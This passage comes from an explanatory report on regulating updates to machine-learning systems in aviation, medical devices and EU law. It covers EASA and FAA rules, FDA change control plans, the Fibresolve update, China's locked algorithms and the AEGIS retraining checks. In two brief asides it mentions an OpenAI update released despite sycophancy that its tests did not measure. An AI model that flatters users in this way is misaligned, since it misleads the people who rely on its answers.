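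Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos (2024), in *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations*, point out that further training of a reinforcement learning model may redefine the whole relationship between inputs and actions rather than simply extend what the model already did. They conclude that the result is a new model, which needs to be certified again if its use is safety-critical. Their paper is a proposal from researchers at Delft University of Technology, but its reasoning is consistent with how EASA treats other models.

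All this makes updates slow. Cursor's five-hour cycle of retraining and release would be very hard to reconcile with it.

### The American distinction between learned and learning AI

In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) similarly distinguishes "learned" AI, which is static in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and treats them as needing different kinds of assurance. The frozen detector is learned AI, as is a version that its manufacturer retrains on the ground, while a detector that adjusted itself in flight would be learning AI.

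The two agencies differ mainly in how far they have progressed. The FAA's roadmap is a plan for developing methods of assurance, while EASA has written detailed objectives for applicants and rejected online learning for now. The FAA was concerned about changing systems before the roadmap, and Ribeiro and colleagues quote an earlier research plan in which the agency named the "evolving, non-deterministic nature" of these algorithms as a difficulty for certification.

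### Is freezing worth its cost?

Suppose a manufacturer sells 200 aircraft, each with a detector that learns to be less sensitive when its pilot dismisses an alert. At an airfield full of gliders, pilots dismiss many alerts because they have already seen the glider. Their detectors gradually learn to ignore distant gliders, including any the pilot has not seen. The pilots' feedback has the same weakness as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI used to train GPT-4o.

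After a year, the aircraft may be running up to 200 different models, and the 3% miss rate from the original test no longer applies to any of them. If one aircraft has a collision, investigators must find out what its detector had learned by that day. Even if they succeed, they can't tell whether the other 199 have the same fault without testing each one.

With a frozen model, investigators can load the approved version, feed in the recorded images and see whether it misses the other aircraft again. If it does, every detector running that version has the fault, and a single directive can cover them all. A correction that works on one will also work on the rest if they have the same hardware and settings. These are large advantages in aviation, which depends on learning from rare accidents.

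The main objection to freezing a model is that the world keeps changing after the model stops learning. The frozen detector in the earlier example was missing more than twice as many aircraft as it did when EASA approved it. The usual reply is that the manufacturer can retrain the model on the ground. This is convincing for the detector, because new types of aircraft take years to become common, which leaves time to collect images, train a new version and test it. A model trained on recordings from the whole fleet would also learn more about a rare aircraft than any one detector could from its own recordings.

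The reply is weaker where conditions change quickly. A flight controller that had to compensate for a damaged wing would need to adapt within seconds, and a version approved the following year would come too late. Engineers could train a frozen controller on many kinds of simulated damage in advance, but it might still meet a kind they had not anticipated. A ban on learning in flight is most limiting in such cases, but learning the wrong thing would also be most dangerous in them. Such a controller would probably need an assurance level at which EASA excludes even frozen models.

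Ribeiro and colleagues raise a different problem. Air traffic produces patterns that nobody can predict from the behaviour of single aircraft. A model could adapt to these patterns by training in real operations, but no legal framework lets researchers deploy such models. A simulator may not reproduce the patterns, and without real deployments researchers struggle to find out how far it falls short. Regulators therefore lack evidence they would need to approve these models.

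Part of that evidence could come from models that have no control over an aircraft. EASA proposes to allow "shadow operations", in which a system runs to gather real-world data, according to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of Issue 03. A manufacturer could run a new detector this way alongside the approved one, compare what each misses, and use the recordings to train the next version on the ground.

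## Medical device changes approved in advance

A US maker of medical software can release a retrained model without a new application if the FDA has already approved that kind of retraining. The approval covers a predetermined change control plan, which lists future changes and the tests each must pass. By approving the plan, the FDA approves how the maker will produce and test later versions. The maker runs the tests itself, and the FDA does not review the results before release. In aviation, by contrast, EASA approves a finished model and treats a later version as a change to the design.

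### How the FDA came to approve changes in advance

Medical devices change often. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) looked at the 1,678 devices that the FDA had approved through its strictest route by the end of 2024. Their makers had filed 53,315 supplementary applications for changes that affected safety or effectiveness, an average of about 32 per device. A model that its maker retrains every few months could need many more.

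In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA proposed that makers of AI software submit two extra documents with their first application: "pre-specifications" setting out what they expected to change, and an "algorithm change protocol" setting out how they would keep the changed device safe.

Congress gave advance approval of changes an explicit legal basis in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the main US statute on food, drugs and medical devices. A change consistent with an approved plan now needs no new application, even if it normally would. The device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a maker cannot get a weak product approved by promising to improve it. A competitor that seeks clearance by showing that its product is equivalent to an existing device must compare it with the version that the FDA reviewed, not one that the maker later updated under a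 plan.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers AI-enabled devices on three routes to market: 510(k) clearance for devices equivalent to one already on sale, De Novo classification for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and premarket approval for the riskiest devices. The FDA published the final guidance in December 2024 and issued the current version in August 2025. The guidance makes recommendations, and manufacturers do not have to have a plan.

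Carvalho and colleagues found that 15 of the 1,016 AI-enabled devices the FDA had authorised by the end of 2024, or about 1.5%, had a plan for changes approved in advance. Another 38 devices with plans did not use AI. The FDA had authorised hundreds of the AI-enabled devices before the 2022 law on such plans, so the low share doesn't show that makers dislike them.

### The three parts of a plan

A hypothetical program flags possible collapsed lungs on adults' chest X-rays so that a radiologist reads those images first. Its maker expects to make three changes over the next few years and submits a plan for them with its application.

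The first part of the plan, the description of modifications, lists each change, the reason for it and its limits. According to Carvalho and colleagues, qualifying changes usually concern the device's measured performance (for example, after retraining on new data), its inputs and the equipment it works with, or how it is used.

The modification protocol explains how the maker will carry out and test each change. It covers four matters: how the maker will collect, label and divide new data, how it will retrain the model, how it will evaluate the result, and how it will deliver the update and inform users. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators coordinate their approaches, calls this part the "change plan". IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) recommends linking each change to its own test.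 The test should show that the change achieves its purpose and that the rest of the device still meets its earlier requirements. For the X-ray program, the links might look like this:

| Planned change | Test before the change takes effect | How it reaches hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on newer X-rays | Finds at least 90% of collapsed lungs in 400 new cases, with at most 60 false alarms per 1,000 images | An engineer approves one version for all hospitals |
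| Accept images from another brand of X-ray machine | Meets the same limits on images from that brand | An engineer approves one version for all hospitals |
| Adjust the alert threshold to a hospital's own machines | Meets the same limits on that hospital's recent images | The software adjusts itself within a fixed range |

The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias against some patients. It also has to cover the combined effect of the changes. Suppose the X-ray program now raises 45 false alarms per 1,000 images. Retraining alone would bring this to 55, and the threshold adjustment alone to 58. Both are under the limit of 60, but the two changes together might bring it to 68. The maker would miss this if it tested each change only against the original version.

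### Automatic changes and changes at one site

The description of modifications also has to specify whether each change is automatic or manual. The software makes automatic changes by itself. A manual change needs a person to act, review or decide, and that person may be the patient or work for the manufacturer or a hospital. A plan can combine the two. For example, the software could prepare an update that an engineer must approve.

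Another choice is whether every device gets the same change. IMDRF calls a change global if it is uniform and local if it differs between clinical sites or individual patients. A global change to the X-ray program produces one new version, which the maker can test once. If 50 hospitals adjust their own thresholds, there may be 50 versions to test and track.

This is much easier to manage than the imaginary aircraft fleet, where each detector learned from its own pilots, because only the threshold changes and the plan limits its range. The maker can test the lowest and highest permitted thresholds before any hospital uses them, which it could not do for a model whose millions of parameters all changed freely.

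An automatic change still has to pass its test before it takes effect, though software might run the test without human help. IMDRF expects a plan to include a mechanism that blocks any change that cannot meet the acceptance criteria. Online learning that alters the parameters after every patient leaves no time for the test. The "continuous learning model" that Carvalho and colleagues describe under a plan is ordinary retraining, with a test before each release.

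No authorised plan is publicly known to permit online learning without a check on each change. The FDA recommends that makers publish a summary of the planned changes, the test methods, the performance requirements and how users will hear about updates. Such a summary would normally reveal a plan for unchecked learning, although a brief one might be unclear.

### Changes outside the plan and failed tests

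A plan can cover only changes within the device's original intended use. The maker of the X-ray program could not use its plan to add pneumonia diagnosis, or to offer the program for children when the FDA had authorised it for adults. The maker might be able to use newer data to improve the program for people over 80, since they were already among the intended patients. A change that the plan does not describe must follow the ordinary rules, which may require a new application.

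Makers usually need authorisation to revise the plan too, because otherwise a maker whose update produced 70 false alarms per 1,000 images could raise the limit from 60 to 80. IMDRF notes that some countries may allow minor revisions without authorisation. Because the plan can change, regulators and makers also need to track which version is in force.

When a change fails its test, the maker records the failure and does not release the change, so hospitals keep using the version they have. This is safe if that version still works well, but the maker may have been retraining the model because drift had made it worse. In that case, the maker might have to warn hospitals or restrict the device's use while it looks for a better correction.

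The maker may also retrain and try again, which makes it more likely that an inadequate version will pass by chance. If each inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing and the maker tries ten, with independent results, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. A protocol can reduce this risk by limiting the number of attempts or requiring new test cases for each.

### Five principles for regulators in different countries

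IMDRF published its document in August 2026 to bring national approaches closer together. Its five principles have the same headings as a set that the FDA and the British and Canadian regulators issued in 2023:

1. **Focused and bounded.** The plan describes particular changes in enough detail to judge their safety, and they stay within the original intended use.
2. **Risk-based.** The maker designs and uses the plan according to the risks involved, as part of its wider risk management.
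3. **Evidence-based.** Evidence from the whole life of the device shows that it remains safe and effective and that its benefits outweigh its risks.
4. **Transparent.** Users know how the device performs before and after a change, and regulators get enough information to decide on the plan.
5. **Total product lifecycle.** The maker keeps taking account of new data and users' experience, from development until the device goes out of use.

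The first principle probably has the most practical effect, because it gives a regulator grounds to refuse a plan as vague as "improve the model". The others mostly restate what good makers of medical devices already do. None of the principles is binding, and IMDRF acknowledges that some countries may not accept plans at all. A company that sells the same software worldwide may therefore be able to update it in one country while waiting for permission in another.

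### Fibresolve's second version

Fibresolve, made by the Californian company IMVARIA, has such a plan. The device analyses CT scans of the chest for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Doctors have to distinguish IPF from more than 200 other lung diseases. If the scans are inconclusive, the patient may need a surgical biopsy, which can cause serious complications or death. The FDA authorised Fibresolve in 2024 as an aid to diagnosis before invasive tests, and authorised its plan at the same time.

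*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the first update. The plan has the two-part structure from the FDA's 2019 paper, with pre-specifications for the permitted types of change and a protocol for developing and testing them. Version 1 used only the scan. For version 2, IMVARIA made one of the permitted changes by adding a second neural network, which uses the scan together with the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath). Version 2 combines the outputs of the two networks. When the extra information is missing, Fibresolve uses version 1.

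The developers trained the new network on the same group of more than 2,000 patients that they had used for version 1. The extra measurements were available for 63% of the training cases. They tested both versions on 300 patients from two US centres, none of whom were in the training data. Of these 300, 83 had IPF. Surgical tissue supported the diagnosis for almost 95% of the test patients, so the diagnoses used to judge the two versions were unusually reliable.

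The protocol required version 2 to meet the same endpoints as version 1. Its sensitivity, the share of patients with IPF whom it identifies, had to be above 30%. Its specificity, the share of other patients whom it rules out, had to be above 80%. The developers also had to show, after allowing for statistical uncertainty, that neither measure was lower than version 1's by 10 percentage points or more.

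| Test result | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All scans: IPF identified | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
| All scans: other diseases ruled out | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |
| Thin-slice scans: IPF identified | 22 of 40 (55.0%) | 23 of 40 (57.5%) |
| Thin-slice scans: other diseases ruled out | 80 of 97 (82.5%) | 82 of 97 (84.5%) |

Fibresolve is intended for detailed images called thin-slice scans. Version 2 passed, but the improvement is small enough to be due to chance. The versions disagreed about 10 of the 300 patients, and the published figures imply that version 2 was right about 8 of them. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time. Each version identified only 11.8% of the patients with IPF whose lung function was still well preserved.

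The 10-point margin is also generous. The 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1. If IMVARIA had started with version 2 and replaced it with version 1, the interval would have run from a loss of 9.1 points to a gain of 1.2. The replacement would still have passed, because the test only had to rule out a loss of 10 points or more.

Testing both versions on the same 300 patients rules out differences between patients as an explanation for differences in the results. But the developers knew how version 1 had performed on this group when they built version 2, which could have influenced their choices even though they did not train on these patients. The data also came from registries and trials that ran between 2005 and 2018, so the test cannot show whether drift has since affected either version.

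The protocol called for checking that version 2 was no worse than version 1 in patient subgroups. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues report broadly consistent results, but they call the subgroup analyses exploratory and do not use them to support claims about particular groups. About 86% of the test patients were White, so there is little evidence about how the update affects other patients.

The people who reported these results say they developed Fibresolve, and IMVARIA is one of their three listed affiliations, so they had a stake in the outcome. The full design and training procedure are proprietary, so outsiders can check the arithmetic but cannot rebuild the model. The results may still be right, but confidence in them depends heavily on the FDA's advance review of the protocol, because no independent tester had to confirm them.

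### China's locked algorithms

China's medical regulator, the National Medical Products Administration (NMPA), does not allow a device to learn while doctors are using it. Liu and Yu (2026) explain in *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* that the algorithm must be locked and must always give the same result for the same input. The maker can still retrain it separately and issue an update. Whether the NMPA must review the update depends on whether the change is major or minor.

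A change to the algorithm itself normally counts as major, and the maker must submit it for review. If the maker has only added training data, it compares the new version's performance with that of the version last registered. A statistically significant difference makes the change major. Otherwise it is minor, and the maker can handle it through its own quality management system. According to Liu and Yu, a significant improvement requires a review just as a significant decline does.

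Fibresolve's update would probably have been a major change in China, because it added a new neural network. The update showed no clear difference in performance, but China applies that test to updates that only add data. In the United States, IMVARIA did not need to file a new application because of the plan.

Comparing each new version with the last registered one reveals losses that build up over several updates. Suppose a model's sensitivity falls by 2 points in each of five updates. A maker that compared each version only with the one before would see a loss of 2 points each time, while a comparison with the registered version would show a loss of 10 points after the fifth update.

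Relying on statistical significance is riskier, because significance depends on how many patients the maker tests. Suppose retraining lowers a model's sensitivity from 90% to 85%. If the maker tests each version on a separate group of 200 patients with the disease, the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level, and the change counts as minor. With 2,000 patients in each group, the same difference is significant and requires a review. A maker that tests fewer patients is less likely to face a review, unless the NMPA insists on a larger sample.

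A margin like Fibresolve's has the opposite effect. With 200 patients in each group, the update fails because the true loss could plausibly exceed 10 points, but with 2,000 it passes because the loss is almost certainly smaller. This rule benefits makers who test thoroughly, but it also lets them release a version known to be worse. A regulator that adopted it would need to choose a margin small enough for patients to accept.

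China also addresses the problem of makers testing their own products. A maker can have an independent laboratory test its device on an "assessment dataset" that the maker cannot access. The NMPA does not require this, but regards it as a strong point in an application. Liu and Yu acknowledge that there is little direct public evidence that China's approach makes devices safer. One of their listed affiliations is a research institute of United Imaging Healthcare, a medical device maker.

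### Britain's proposal for staged authorisation

Britain may soon let hospitals use some AI models before the models have full authorisation. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025, and the Commission published its recommendations a year later. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares the proposed staged authorisation to L-plates, the signs that learner drivers must display on their cars.

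A new model would first be used under close supervision and tight restrictions. If it proved safe and effective with real patients, it could receive fuller authorisation. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that one route would be a partnership with healthcare providers that can show they are ready to use AI. These providers would apply extra risk controls and gather evidence for the full authorisation. The Commission also wants devices to be monitored throughout their working lives and the public to be able to look up safety information, including adverse incidents.

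Supervised use could reveal problems that historical data cannot, such as doctors ignoring a program's warnings. It is less suited to finding rare harms. If 3,000 patients go through the supervised stage without a serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. If the maker retrains the model halfway through, only some of those patients provide evidence about the version that would receive full authorisation.

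The Commission is an independent advisory body without statutory powers, so its recommendations do not change the law. The MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026) records that the government accepted all 44 of them on 6 October 2026 and set out its first steps. The government and the MHRA still have to turn this political commitment into a working route to market. The Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) reports that the MHRA has opened applications for the third phase of AI Airlock, its programme for working through regulatory problems with real products. This phase will focus on post-market monitoring and on managing devices safely throughout their lives.

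Staged authorisation, which governs how a new model enters use, could work together with change control plans, which govern how it may change later. According to the Commission's *Summary Minutes Sixth Meeting of National Commission into the Regulation of AI* (2026), members agreed at a March 2026 meeting to consider how to build post-market monitoring into change control plans and how to monitor AI systems that will be able to produce other AI systems.

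### Changes that nobody foresaw

A plan can cover only the changes a maker thinks of before approval. In a passage quoted by HTN, the British commission warns that as devices adapt more, "it will become more difficult and impractical to identify and assure changes" before a device goes on sale.

For the list of changes, the limitation is inconvenient but not dangerous. A maker can plan to retrain on newer X-rays without predicting what they will look like. If it later wants to make a change it never considered, it can apply to the FDA in the ordinary way. This takes longer, but a new review is useful because nobody has yet examined the risks of that change. Makers could avoid some of these applications by describing their changes more broadly, but the FDA would then be approving changes without knowing much about them.

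Tests that the maker wrote years earlier are a greater danger, because they can miss a new problem even when the plan foresaw the change. Suppose a new lung infection spreads after the FDA has authorised the X-ray program. The maker retrains the model, as its plan allows, and tests it on 400 new cases of collapsed lung, only 8 of them in patients with the infection. The model detects 2 of those 8 cases and 362 of the other 392. Its overall sensitivity is 91%, above the required 90%, so it passes despite missing three-quarters of the collapsed lungs in infected patients. OpenAI similarly released its HH update after good results on tests that did not measure sycophancy.

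The EU's exemption for changes that providers plan in advance carries the same risk. Monitoring can reduce it if the plan states when the maker must stop relying on the old tests. For the X-ray program, the FDA could require the maker to suspend updates under the plan once more than 1% of the program's images came from patients with a condition that was absent when the FDA approved the tests. The maker would then have to add a separate test for those patients and get the revised plan authorised before releasing another version.

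## Testing a retrained medical model before release

A change control plan commits a maker to testing each new version of a medical model. The maker still has to decide how good a version must be, which earlier version to compare it with, and how to notice if the model already in hospitals is getting worse. Gradual decline rarely produces an event that anyone would report, so the maker can't rely on reports of harm to detect it. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that applies fixed rules to every retrained version and separately monitors the one in use.

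### Why incident reports miss gradual decline

In the United States, makers of medical devices must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. The FDA collects these reports in a database called MAUDE. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) matched AI devices that the FDA had authorised between 2010 and 2023 to MAUDE reports from the same years, which gave them 823 devices and 943 reports.

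Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports. They are not necessarily the most dangerous, because a conscientious maker may report more and the database does not record how often people use each device. None of the reports gave the location of the event, and 32% gave no date, compared with about 22% for medical devices in general. Two reports were classified as deaths, but neither description links the death to the device.

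Better record-keeping could correct these faults, but it would not reveal a gradual loss of accuracy, because each report concerns a single event and the loss appears only across many patients. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that predicts an 80% chance of a disease for each of 100 patients, only 30 of whom have it. The device is badly wrong, but no single prediction is clearly a malfunction, because a patient with an 80% chance of disease still has a 20% chance of being healthy. Drift is just as hard to report, since a change in the patient population is not an adverse event.

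The study does not show how many of the 823 devices got worse, because the database does not record this. For the same reason, a low number of reports is weak evidence of safety. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found reported adverse events for only 5.2% of the AI devices cleared by July 2023.

Babic and colleagues suggest that makers send the FDA an update every three months if they have significantly changed the training data or the conditions of use. Makers would also check whether similar patients get similar results. The FDA would then know more about changes to devices, but makers would still need a rule for deciding whether to release a new version.

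### Four decisions and an alarm

AEGIS keeps three datasets: the training data, batches of new cases, and a "Golden" dataset. It checks each new batch for drift, then adds it to the training data. It tests every version of the model on the Golden dataset, which never changes and which developers may not use for training or tuning.

The software then works through a list of checks and stops at the first one that applies. In the main experiment, the model identified intensive care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the checks were as follows:

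| Order | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sensitivity below 0.65, or another safety measure below its minimum | Reject |
| 2 | Sensitivity below 0.66, specificity below 0.60, or sensitivity more than 0.015 below the fixed reference | Clinical review |
| 3 | Minor drift in the new batch, or a concern about fairness or explainability | Conditional approval, with closer monitoring |
| 4 | None of the above | Approve |

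The fixed reference is the first approved version's score on the Golden dataset. The safety check comes first, so a version with a sensitivity of 0.60 is rejected even if its drift alone would have qualified it for conditional approval.

AEGIS also tests the last fully approved version on the new batch. It raises a separate alarm if that version's sensitivity is below 0.65 or clearly lower than its score on the Golden dataset, or if the batch shows major drift. The worst outcome is a rejection together with an alarm, because the model in use is then at risk and there is no acceptable replacement.

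To make each decision auditable, the design requires a log of the scores, thresholds, drift statistics and reasons, along with fingerprints of the datasets.

### How AEGIS measures drift

For the sepsis model, AEGIS monitors 34 features, which are summaries of a patient's measurements and records. It compares each feature's values in the new batch with those in earlier data, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is based on the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The drift score is the share of features that have changed by a statistically significant amount:

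S = (1/K) · Σ 1[pⱼ < α/K]

Here K is the number of features, and pⱼ is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed for feature j if nothing had really changed. The bracket equals 1 when the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The significance level α is commonly 0.05. Dividing α by K, known as the Bonferroni correction, compensates for running 34 tests, each of which could give a false alarm. If 14 of the 34 features have changed, the score is 14/34, or 0.412.

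A score from 0.30 to 0.70 counts as minor drift, and one above 0.90 as major drift. Afdideh and colleagues left a gap between the two ranges so that decisions would not flip back and forth near a boundary. But the gap also means that a larger change can get less scrutiny. If nothing else is wrong, a new version that scores 0.50 gets closer monitoring, while one that scores 0.80 gets ordinary approval without an alarm.

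The score detects data drift but not concept drift. If a new strain of bacteria caused sepsis in patients whose readings used to be harmless, the score would stay at 0 while the model missed more cases. The model's worse results might still set off the alarm, but only after doctors had confirmed which patients had sepsis. The paper leaves direct detection of such changes to future work. Because the score treats each feature separately, it would also miss a change in how two features vary together.

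### Eleven versions of the sepsis model

The experiment used public records of 20,336 patients from Hospital A. The researchers put 4,067 of them in the Golden dataset and trained the first version of the model on 8,134 others. They then retrained it ten times, adding data each time. The first five additions were ordinary patients from the same hospital, while the researchers designed the last five to provoke particular decisions.

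| Version | Data added | Sensitivity | Drift score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | First training set | 0.723 | 0.000 | Approve |
| 1–5 | Five batches of ordinary patients | 0.742–0.753 | 0.000 | Approve |
| 6 | Half from Hospital A, half from Hospital B | 0.809 | 0.412 | Conditional approval |
| 7 | 3,000 ordinary records | 0.702 | 0.000 | Clinical review |
| 8 | 100 records with extreme distortions | 0.697 | 1.000 | Approve, with alarm |
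| 9 | 3,000 ordinary records | 0.824 | 0.029 | Approve |
| 10 | 25,000 records with false diagnoses and noise | 0.428 | 1.000 | Reject, with alarm |

Versions 6 to 10 test whether the software follows its rules, and the authors acknowledge that this does not establish how well it would detect unplanned problems. The experiment does show the value of several checks, because a system with only the minimum safety scores would have stopped version 10 and approved all the others.

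Version 7 is the best example. Its sensitivity of 0.702 is above the minimum of 0.65, but it needs review because it is below 0.708, which is the fixed reference of 0.723 minus the tolerance of 0.015. The drop of 0.021 from the reference means 21 more missed cases for every 1,000 patients with sepsis.

Version 7 raised fewer false alarms than version 0, with a specificity of 0.950 compared with 0.933. If about 9% of patients had sepsis, as in the first training set, version 7 would miss about 2 more cases per 1,000 intensive care patients than version 0 and raise about 16 fewer false alarms. Whether this is a good trade-off is a medical question, so a clinical review is a sensible response. The case was also close, as only 59% of the samples led to the same decision when the researchers redrew the test patients at random 1,000 times.

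Version 8's sensitivity was 0.026 below the fixed reference, a larger loss than version 7's. The written rules therefore call for clinical review, but AEGIS approved it. The results section describes its sensitivity as "above all thresholds", which overlooks the comparison with the reference. The order of checks in the Methods contains no exception that would explain the approval.

Elsewhere, the paper attributes the approval to a "gold-standard deferral" connected with the alarm, and acknowledges that a simpler configuration would have sent version 8 to review. The main text never defines this deferral. The name suggests that AEGIS sets aside the comparison with the reference when the alarm goes off, but then the decision would depend on the alarm, and the paper says the two are independent.

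Such an exception could be justified, because a slightly worse replacement may be better than a failing model. But version 8 was scored on the ordinary patients in the Golden dataset, so its score doesn't show that it performs better on the distorted records that set off the alarm. On those ordinary patients, it missed 56 more of every 1,000 sepsis cases than version 5, the last version with full approval, and a clinician should have had the chance to weigh that loss.

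Rejecting version 10 was clearly right, but the corrupted batch that caused the problem stayed in the training data. AEGIS's design calls for experts to review new data before adding them to the training set, whereas the experiment added every batch regardless of the decision. By the end, the corrupted batch made up 51% of the training data, and an eleventh retraining would have used it again.

### Real patients from a second hospital

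To test the drift score without engineered disturbances, the researchers drew batches of patients from Hospital A and Hospital B and compared each batch with a separate random sample of Hospital A's patients. They used 100 batches from each hospital at every batch size.

| Patients in batch | Average score, Hospital B | Hospital B batches flagged at 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.039 | 0% |
| 100 | 0.153 | 0% |
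| 200 | 0.266 | 11% |
| 500 | 0.396 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.538 | 100% |

No batch from Hospital A reached the 0.30 threshold, so there were no false alarms. But with 100 batches, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 3%, even if the batches were fully independent. In batches of 100 or more patients, every Hospital B batch scored higher than every Hospital A batch, but no Hospital B batch reached the threshold at 100 patients, and only 11% did at 200.

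The difference between the hospitals stayed the same, but the average score rose from 0.039 to 0.538 because larger samples make small differences statistically significant. With a fixed threshold, a small hospital that sent 200 patients at a time would therefore usually get no warning of a change that a large one would always detect. The small hospital could combine several batches or use a lower threshold, as the paper suggests, but combining batches would delay the warning.

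No Hospital B batch reached 0.90, so moving the model to another hospital would not set off the alarm through drift alone. Drift also does not necessarily mean that a model has become worse. For example, Version 6, trained partly on patients from Hospital B, found more of the sepsis cases in the Golden dataset than any earlier version, though with more false alarms.

### Brain scans and the choice of reference

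The second experiment used a model that outlines brain tumours on MRI scans. Its Dice score is twice the volume shared by the model's outline and an expert's, divided by the sum of the two volumes, so a perfect match scores 1. The researchers first added scans from 1,150 patients who had already been treated, and then scans from 1,251 patients who had not yet had surgery. These groups really do differ, although the researchers chose when to introduce the difference. The Golden dataset contained scans from 200 treated patients.

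For this model, the researchers switched off conditional approval and clinical review, arguing that a model for planning surgery and radiotherapy is either good enough or not. AEGIS rejected any version that scored below 0.676 or below the last approved version. Versions 1 and 2, trained on few scans, failed. Versions 3 to 7 passed, with scores rising from 0.690 to 0.742. Scores then fell as scans from before surgery accumulated, and AEGIS rejected versions 8 to 12.

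The outcome would have been different if AEGIS had tolerated a loss of 0.019 from one version to the next:

| Version | Score | Change from version 7 | Change from previous version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.723 | −0.019 | −0.019 |
| 9 | 0.714 | −0.028 | −0.009 |
| 10 | 0.706 | −0.036 | −0.008 |
| 11 | 0.707 | −0.035 | +0.001 |
| 12 | 0.698 | −0.044 | −0.009 |

All five versions are within the tolerance when each is compared with its predecessor, but only version 8 is when they are compared with version 7, because each approval lowers the standard for the next version. With a tolerance of τ, comparing each version with its predecessor lets the model's score fall by up to nτ over n updates, or 0.095 over these five, unless it reaches a minimum score first. Comparing every version with a fixed reference limits the total loss to τ. China's comparison with the last registered version sets the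 same limit between registrations.

A fixed reference, however, becomes too lenient when a model improves. The sepsis model reached a sensitivity of 0.753 at version 5, but its reference stayed at 0.723. A later version could therefore lose 0.045 in sensitivity before the comparison triggered a review. One remedy is to compare each version with the best one approved so far, which raises the standard whenever an approved version improves on it and never lowers it.

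A fixed test set can also stop representing the patients. AEGIS rejected version 11 because the model scored 0.707 on treated patients, but the same version scored 0.931 on a new batch of scans from before surgery. Version 7 had scored 0.892 on an earlier batch of pre-surgery scans. The batches contained different patients, so the comparison is rough, but version 11 may have been the better model for people awaiting surgery. A maker that wanted to serve both groups would need a fixed test set for each.

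The alarm performed less well on these real scans. In this experiment, it went off whenever the score on a new batch was lower than on the previous one. The batch sizes imply that scans from before surgery first arrived when AEGIS was assessing version 6. The score then rose from 0.735 to 0.836, so the alarm did not go off for the largest change in the data. It had gone off at version 3, when the score fell by 0.003, well within the chance variation between batches of 200 patients.

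### What a hospital would still need to know

Nobody has tested AEGIS in a clinical trial or on a model in actual use. The sepsis model could not have given early warnings, because it used data from each patient's whole stay in intensive care. One of its most influential features was the length of that stay, which doctors know only when it is over.

The thresholds are illustrative too. The researchers based the minimum sensitivity of 0.65 on published results for existing warning scores, but a maker would have to justify each limit by formally analysing the risks to patients. The fairness limits need particular attention because sensitivity differed by up to 0.12 between age groups or between the sexes without triggering any action, while a fall of 0.021 in overall sensitivity was enough to require a review.

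A maker must also choose measures that detect the relevant kind of failure. The AUC, a common measure, is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Version 10 of the sepsis model missed 57% of cases, yet its AUC was 0.912, barely below the first version's 0.922. Version 10 still ranked patients well, but too few of those with sepsis scored high enough to trigger a warning.

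The AUC can also miss errors in the probabilities that doctors see. In *Beyond P-Values*, Chakraborty (2026) simulated a year in which a disease's frequency gradually changed. The AUC stayed near 0.83, while the average gap between predicted and actual risk grew from 0.02 to 0.12. None of the thresholds that Afdideh and colleagues report for the sepsis model would directly detect such a gap.

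## When an update makes a new system under EU law

The EU's AI Act allows a provider (the company that develops an AI system and sells it under its own name) to keep changing the system after it goes on sale, and even to let it learn from its users. But if a change is a "substantial modification", the Act treats the result as a new system, which needs a new conformity assessment.

This rule applies to high-risk systems, such as hiring software, credit scoring and many medical devices. These systems must meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, and the conformity assessment checks whether they do. Outside bodies help assess many medical devices, but a company that makes hiring software assesses its own product. Among the uses that the Act lists directly, only biometric ones currently require an outside assessment, according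 to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, which amended the Act in July 2026. Aircraft mostly fall outside the Act and remain under aviation law.

### Four questions about a change

Article 3(23) of the Act defines substantial modification, Article 43(4) requires the new assessment, and Article 25 settles who must carry it out. Together they give a sequence of questions about any change to a high-risk system already on sale:

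1. Did the provider foresee or plan the change in the first conformity assessment? If so, the change is not a substantial modification.
2. If not, does the change affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems? If it does, it is a substantial modification.
3. Does the change alter the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system? An unplanned change of this kind is a substantial modification even if the system still meets every requirement.
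4. Who made the change? A customer or other company that makes a substantial modification becomes the provider of the modified system and has to get it assessed.

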